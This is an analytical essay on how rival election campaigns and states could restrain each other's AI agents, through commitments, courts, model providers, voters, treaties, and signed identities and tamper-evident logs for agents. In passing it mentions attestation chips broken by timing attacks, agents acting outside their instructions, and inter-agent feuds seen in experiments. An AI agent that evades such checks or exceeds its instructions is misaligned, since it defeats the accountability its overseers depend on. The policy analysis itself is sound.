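Special hardware can help detect a swapped agent. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can prove to an outsider exactly which code they are running. On recent Nvidia chips, running a language model this way slows it by less than 7 percent. But researchers have broken into such areas, for instance by measuring how long operations take. Brandt also can't be sure what a model will do just by knowing which one is running. In the tests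 of nuclear decisions by Jensen and colleagues, the same model often gave different answers to the same question.

No chip can prove that Alvarez isn't running another agent somewhere else. Patell and Guest think that ruling out hidden AI systems in the United States might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. A campaign can rent an agent for a few dollars, so rivals have no realistic way to check. It makes more sense to penalise the attack, whichever agent carried it out. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rest on promises like this, which rivals can check afterwards. The People's Pledge worked the same way, since Brown had to pay a penalty for advertisements his campaign had no part in. But if the attacker can stay hidden, someone who wants to hurt Alvarez could stage an attack on Brandt and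 let Alvarez lose the deposit.

If two rival election campaigns can lock their agents' instructions, preventing later changes is easier because the lock has to last only until the polls close. States have no such end date, and their AI systems also help to build the next generation, so a guarantee would have to pass from each system to its successor. Patell and Guest warn that a way to make an AI's behaviour permanent would also make any mistakes in it permanent, and that someone could use it to lock in malicious aims.

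If one side promises to hold back as long as the other does, neither has a reason to hurry. Once Alvarez has made this promise, Brandt's best reply is to hold back too. The rush begins when a side adds demands to its promise. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of something both want. Each hopes the other will see the commitment and settle for 40 percent. If checking what the other has done takes time, both may commit before they find out. They have then demanded 120 percent in total, and neither can back down.

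Readable programs can make this worse. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that they also make aggressive commitments more believable, and therefore more tempting. Two AIs could each still demand 60 percent and avoid the damage if they agreed to simulate the resulting fight and accept its outcome. But they would have to leave room for that agreement before locking in their demands, and an AI rushing to commit first may not.

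## Who could enforce restraint from outside?

An outside enforcer can punish attacks even when the rivals have no agreement. Suppose it catches an attacking campaign with probability q and imposes a penalty F, measured in the same points as the payoffs. With the usual numbers, attacking a rival who holds back yields 5 − qF on average, while holding back too yields 3, so the penalty deters attacks when qF is more than 2. It can deter them even in the last week before an election, provided the penalty still hurts afterwards.

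Outside enforcement works only if the enforcer can reach both sides. If the penalty qF is 2.5 for Alvarez and zero for Brandt, and Brandt attacks, Alvarez gets 0 by holding back and 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 by hitting back, so Alvarez does better to hold back.

Four kinds of enforcer might do the job:

| Enforcer | What they can see | Whom they can punish | Speed | Same treatment for both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
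| Courts and election officials | Public advertisements, and private records once a case is open | Campaigns, and in some states anyone who spreads a fake | Usually weeks or months | On paper, with gaps between states and offices |
| Model providers and platforms | What their own customers do | Their own customers | Minutes to days | Only if both sides depend on them |
| Voters | Public advertisements and their own conversations | Candidates on the ballot | Election day | No, because of party loyalty |
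| Other states | Attacks, but often not who ordered them | Governments, through sanctions or retaliation | Hours to years | No, because strong states are harder to punish |

### Labels and bans

In October 2026, four US states prohibited some uses of deepfakes in political advertisements and another 27 required disclosure, according to Solender. No federal law dealt specifically with AI-generated political advertisements.

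Sources disagree even on how many states have bans. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas, while Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) describes Oregon's law as a disclosure rule. Oregon passed that law in 2024, but the public broadcaster OPB (2026) reported that it faced its first test only in 2026.

A disclosure rule still allows an attack ad to run. In Michigan, the super PAC Front Line Action ran an ad showing the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed playing an invented board game with cards such as "Death to America". The ad carried a written and a spoken notice that AI had helped to make it, and many states require only such a notice. Georgia has no disclosure rule, so the fake scenes of Jon Ossoff needed no notice.

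Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) describes two experiments with 7,579 Americans in which warnings on misleading AI images made people less likely to believe the images' claims. Labels that said only that AI had made the image hardly changed people's willingness to share it.

The same article compares two laws from 2026. Louisiana requires a label on certain advertisements that falsely depict candidates, but not if the candidate is running for federal office. Violators risk up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $2,000. Average spending per AI advertisement was almost $490,000 by the September count, so the fine alone would be trivial. In Louisiana, campaign calls that use AI to imitate a public figure's voice must also disclose this at the start. That rule would not cover an AI caller with an invented voice,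 like the one that phoned Pennsylvania voters in 2023.

Maryland bans certain deepfakes even if they are labeled. The ban applies when a fake looks or sounds genuine and the person responsible knowingly or recklessly produced materially false information, with an aim such as influencing someone's vote. Prosecutors must also show actual or intended harm to a voter, but the law doesn't define harm. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $5,000 fine.

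Laws that cover only campaigns are easy to sidestep. Many of them don't apply to ordinary social media users, as The Express Tribune notes, so a campaign could leave its most deceptive videos to enthusiastic supporters.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution gives political speech very strong protection. When a law restricts speech because of its content, judges apply strict scrutiny. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Laws on political deepfakes have often failed the second requirement:

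| Law | What the courts did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839, a ban on deceptive election media | Blocked most of it in October 2024 and struck it down in 2025 | Too broad and too vague |
| California AB 2655, a duty on platforms to block deepfakes | Struck it down in August 2025 | Federal law protects platforms |
| Hawaii Act 191, a ban on deceptive election media | Struck it down in January 2026 | Too broad, and it treated speakers differently |
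| Minnesota's ban | Left it in force in February 2026 | The challenger had waited too long |
| Montana SB 25, limits on AI in campaign material | Blocked it for two plaintiffs in September 2026 | Too broad |

The video maker Christopher Kohls challenged California's AB 2839, a law meant to protect elections, in court on the day the governor signed it. The October order, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), held that the state had not chosen the least restrictive means of protecting elections. The final ruling, *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025), struck down the whole law. According to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by his lawyers, California could not tell the court whether Kohls's own video was illegal. Speakers who can't find out what a law forbids may stay silent to be safe.

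Calvert (2026) explains in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* that Hawaii had made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or changing how people vote. The law did not require that anyone actually be harmed. In a ruling excerpted by Reason (2026), the court called that risk "speculative and unquantifiable". Hawaii accepted that less restrictive measures existed and argued only that they would be less effective.

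That argument deserves more weight in an election than in most disputes, because the usual remedies for a lie may be inadequate. A reply may not reach everyone who saw the fake, and winning damages for defamation doesn't give a defeated candidate the office. But almost any effective attack risks harming its target's prospects, so a law that uses such harm as its test gives prosecutors a great deal of discretion over political argument. Satire is especially exposed because it often attributes invented words to politicians.

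The alterations in dispute can be small. In Montana's case, a political committee called Accountability in State Government had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates. The judge agreed that protecting elections was a compelling interest but held that the law restricted speech based on its content and viewpoint, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that Montana required disclaimers on negative AI advertisements. A rule that burdens criticism but not praise is clearly open to challenge as viewpoint discrimination, and a labelling rule that covered both might stand a better chance.

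The order protects only the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reported that it cleared the advertisements they had planned for the general election. Other groups that printed the same kind of flyer could still face enforcement. In a race between the committee's favourite and a candidate whose allies had not sued, only those allies could be penalised, which is the one-sided penalty that leaves Alvarez worse off.

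Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes has survived so far without a ruling that it is constitutional. An appeals court refused to suspend it because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). Elon Musk's X also failed to get an early ruling against the law because it had not shown that the law could harm the company (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025).

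### Can a court act before polling day?

The quickest ruling among these cases helped the speaker. Judge John Mendez blocked California's law on 2 October 2024, 15 days after Kohls sued, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Candidates who complain about a fake have waited longer. One target of the Montana flyers filed a complaint on 20 April 2026, and 149 days later the judge ruled in favour of the committee that had made the flyers.

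*AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) describes several attempts to move faster. In August, the Wisconsin congressman Derrick Van Orden posted a video in which an AI version of his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, said she wanted to take advantage of as much corruption as possible. On 30 September, her lawyers sent him a letter demanding that he stop. He replied with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist". The recipient of a warning letter can ignore it without consequence unless a court is likely to back it up.

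In Texas, the Democrat Vikki Goodwin filed a criminal complaint over AI advertisements by Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick that showed her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". The state's ban covers the 30 days before an election, which in 2026 meant from 4 October. Goodwin argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting, because a later start leaves some voters unprotected. Patrick's campaign called the video "obvious parody" but later removed it. The complaint may have led to the removal without any ruling, although the campaign could have had other reasons.

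Most states with a time limit use 90 days. A longer period protects more voters, but it also restricts more speech, which makes a constitutional challenge more likely. Precise wording involves a similar tradeoff. Maryland's requirements of knowledge, purpose and harm should make its ban easier to defend than Hawaii's, but a prosecutor has to prove each one, which takes time.

Some other countries have faster procedures. Brazil, for example, gives judges 72 hours to rule on a candidate's right of reply. A right of reply adds speech instead of removing it, so it might be easier to reconcile with the First Amendment, but forcing an American campaign to publish its opponent's answer would also raise free-speech problems.

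### Companies that supply both sides

A model provider can refuse a request to create a fake, and a platform can take down an advertisement within minutes. If Alvarez and Brandt rent agents from the same company, that company can hold both to the same limit without either having to trust the other.

AI providers already have rules on political use. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning. Anthropic relaxed a broader ban the same year but still forbade deceptive political uses and voter targeting. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have disclosure rules for political advertisements, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

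The clearest case of enforcement is still OpenAI's suspension of the developer behind Dean.Bot in January 2024. The bot was easy to find because it was public and used a candidate's name. A campaign that asks for one insulting scene at a time, through an advertising agency's account, is much harder to recognise. The companies' rules didn't keep AI out of the midterms, but we can't tell from the number of AI advertisements how many requests the companies refused.

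Platforms can enforce such rules, but they don't have to. FindLaw notes that X dropped many of its earlier restrictions under Musk. California tried to require large platforms to block deceptive videos of candidates. According to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, Judge Mendez held that the state's rule is overridden by Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. California has appealed.

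States may have more success regulating the companies that make the tools. In May 2026, Minnesota banned AI services that generate fake nude images of real people. Musk's AI company sued five days before the ban was due to take effect. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) reports that a federal judge twice refused to suspend the ban and remarked that a company fearing irreparable harm would have acted sooner. A commentator on MPR News (2026) thought this law much easier to defend than California's, because intimate images aren't protected political speech. The case is therefore a weak precedent for making providers refuse to generate political fakes.

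#### Models outside the providers' control

A provider loses control of a model once anyone can download it. Suppose the best downloadable models are three months behind the best closed ones. If every leading provider had refused to help with attacks in June, a campaign could have downloaded a model as good as June's best by about September, with two months left to use it.

For many attacks, the gap between downloadable and commercial models hardly matters. Making a fake video of an opponent doesn't take the most capable model. Providers' limits would matter more for agents that have to hold a persuasive conversation or break into a well-defended network, where the newest models may have a real advantage. Even there, limits on paying customers could put the side that obeys them at a disadvantage. If Alvarez's campaign uses a restricted commercial agent and Brandt's runs a downloaded one,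 the provider can restrain only Alvarez's.

When rivals rent agents from different companies, each provider also sees only half of the exchange. Alvarez's provider and Brandt's might each see their own agent answering provocations, and neither would know which agent had started it. SIPRI points out that no framework requires or even enables AI companies to test how their agents behave with one another's.

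#### A private referee

A company that can restrain both campaigns can also favour one of them. Stacy Garrity's fake of Josh Shapiro attacked him over data centers, which AI companies need. A provider that refused to make it would be enforcing a reasonable rule against invented quotations, but it would also be suppressing criticism of its own industry. Musk owns a platform and an AI company, and he spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Donald Trump.

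Mistakes would also be hard to repair. If a provider wrongly suspends a campaign's agent on the last Saturday before an election, the campaign loses its canvassers for the weekend and may have nobody to appeal to before the vote on Tuesday. Published rules, the same notice for both sides and a quick independent appeal would reduce the danger, but they would also slow the provider down, and speed is its main advantage over a court.

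### Would voters punish it?

Voters can punish a candidate on election day, when rivals no longer can. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested whether people object to AI in campaign outreach, separately from whether it persuades them. They surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom in February and March 2026.

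Each participant named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that took a different position on it and wanted to contact people. The description randomly varied whether the contact came from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether its purpose was to inform or to persuade. Participants answered on seven-point scales. The table shows how far each change moved the average answer, with asterisks marking differences that could be due to chance.

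| Outcome | Persuading instead of informing, US | Same, UK | AI instead of a human, US | Same, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18* | −0.23 | 0.02* | −0.03* |
| Feeling that the contact threatens one's freedom | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
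| Negative view of the organisations responsible | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

People disliked persuasion because it made them feel pressured. They also disliked the use of AI, but their objection was more that a machine shouldn't be doing this job. AI's effect on their views of the organisations responsible was about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries, well above the usual benchmark for a small effect.

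Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected people to react especially badly to a machine that tried to persuade them. They found no sign of this in the United States and the opposite in the United Kingdom, where their estimates imply that using AI worsened views of the organisations by about 0.63 points when the aim was to inform, but by only 0.33 when it was to persuade. A campaign that people already resent has less goodwill to lose by using a chatbot, so this penalty falls more heavily on harmless uses of AI than on aggressive ones.

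#### From a survey answer to a vote

None of this shows that a campaign would lose votes. Participants judged a description rather than a real conversation, and nobody measured what they did afterwards. They were as willing to talk to the chatbot as to a human, though not very willing to talk to either. The campaign also opposed them on an issue they cared about, so many might never have voted for its candidate anyway. An earlier US experiment found that people disapproved of deceptive uses of AI, but it found no significant damage to the party responsible.

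Suppose Brandt's agent contacts a tenth of the electorate. If it persuades 2 percent of those people to support Brandt and drives away 1 percent who would otherwise have done so, Brandt still gains 0.1 percent of the electorate. Voters' dislike of the agent deters Brandt only if the agent loses more votes than it wins. Annoying people who were always going to vote for Alvarez doesn't add to the loss.

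The penalty would also restrain the parties unequally. Republicans are less sceptical of AI than Americans in general, so a Democratic candidate could face a larger penalty than a Republican for the same tactic.

Voters also have to know that AI was involved. They can learn this from a label, but labels may hurt the campaign that uses them, according to a summary of the research that Kuckuk (2025) presented to Vermont legislators. If voters punish campaigns that label AI material and never discover the unlabelled material, campaigns have a reason to hide their use of AI. Neither voter disapproval nor a disclosure law is much use alone, because voters need someone else to detect unlabelled material, and the law works better when voters care about the label.

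### Rival states

No court can order a powerful government to stop an attack. Other states can impose sanctions, retaliate or leave an agreement, but first they need to know that someone broke it. Nuclear arms control partly solved this problem with physical inspection. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads.

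*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that AI has no equivalent of that detector. An inspector could examine a model and still be unable to show what it would do in a crisis. Researchers are trying to explain models' behaviour from their internal computations, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts on both sides would have to accept. The paper also cites Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who argue that nuclear experience transfers badly to AI because private companies lead its development, its products are digital, and it changes faster than diplomats negotiate. Nuclear agreements are themselves weakening, and New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

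The argument is strongest against treaties that limit what an AI system is able or inclined to do. A treaty could instead ban particular acts, such as using agents to disable hospitals or power grids. Victims would notice a breach without inspecting any model, but they would still have to establish who was behind it and, in a case of theft, why. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking ran into both problems.

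#### Talking before retaliating

States can also reduce misunderstandings without limiting any weapon, through what diplomats call confidence-building measures. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. A similar line for AI incidents would let one government tell another that an intrusion came from an agent acting outside its instructions, before the other treated it as an attack.

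Two AI agents that have 1,000 exchanges a day would have about 21 more during a half-hour phone call between officials. A hotline would therefore need an automatic pause that stops both agents while the officials talk. It would also need a way to check a government's claim that it did not order an attack, since a government that had ordered one would make the same claim.

Existing understandings on military AI are modest. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. By then, more than 50 governments had endorsed an American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI, but China and Russia had not. Neither the agreement nor the declaration is binding or provides for inspections. They may still help, because a government that has publicly accepted a limit will find it more awkward to defend crossing it.

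SIPRI proposes neutral environments where models from different providers could be tested together before deployment. It suggests that the UN's International Telecommunication Union or the network of national AI safety institutes could help coordinate them. Such tests might have revealed the feuds between agents in Anthropic's experiments before they happened in real use. But governments are unlikely to submit their best cyber agents, since a rival could learn from the tests how to defeat them.

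Some strategists would rely on force instead. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI. This would not require a court, but states would need good intelligence about what their rivals were building, and a mistaken act of sabotage would start the conflict the proposal was meant to prevent.

### Identifying agents and recording what they do

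All four enforcers have trouble finding out who is responsible. One remedy would be to give each agent an identity that others can check. A registrar would confirm which campaign or company an agent works for and issue it a digital key. The agent would sign every message and advertisement with the key, and anyone could verify the signature but not forge it.

A log would record what the agent did and which instructions it had at the time. To make tampering visible, each entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it. If Alvarez's staff later deleted an order to attack, every code after the deletion would no longer match. The campaign could give the latest code to an outsider each night, so that later changes to the log could be detected without revealing its contents.

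Colorado law requires the data attached to a political deepfake to include the name of the AI tool that made it and the date and time it was made, according to MultiState. That would help an investigator find the company behind the tool, but it doesn't identify the person who used it.

Each enforcer would use these records differently. A judge could see within a day whether a campaign had ordered a fake, instead of waiting months for documents. Providers could notice that two agents that behaved differently worked for the same principal. Voters could check who was behind a call. A government whose agent had broken into a foreign network could release the relevant part of the log to show that nobody had ordered the break-in. That would be a more convincing apology than the one the German soldier shouted across the trenches.

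Better evidence also makes threats more effective. In the earlier example of a victim who retaliates on weak evidence, attacking added only 1 point to the rival's expected loss. If records let the victim punish a guilty rival 80 percent of the time and an innocent one only 10 percent of the time, attacking would add 7 points for the same punishment.

But attackers won't sign their attacks. Anyone with a downloaded model can run it without a key or a log, and anyone who steals Brandt's key can make an attack look like Brandt's. Identification is most useful where someone can refuse entry to agents that lack it. A platform could reject unsigned political advertisements, and a telephone company could block unsigned automated calls, but a network that a hostile state wants to break into has no such gatekeeper.

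#### The cost in privacy

An agent that talked with 1 percent of a state's 5 million voters would leave a record of 50,000 people's political views, and perhaps of their health, debts and immigration status. Hackers would want that record, and so might a future government. People who know about the record may also speak less freely, which would make the conversations less useful to everyone.

Campaigns would also lose some privacy, because logs contain their strategy and an opponent could bring a weak lawsuit just to read them. Small groups and individual critics have more to fear from having to register. In 1995, the US Supreme Court protected the right to hand out anonymous political leaflets, so a rule requiring every political agent to name its principal would probably face the same kind of challenge as the deepfake laws.

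Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. The registrar could keep a principal's name sealed until a judge ordered its release, and an independent body could hold the logs and delete them once the deadline for contesting the election had passed. Replacing voters' names with codes would also help, although a long conversation about someone's job, family and illness can identify that person even without a name.
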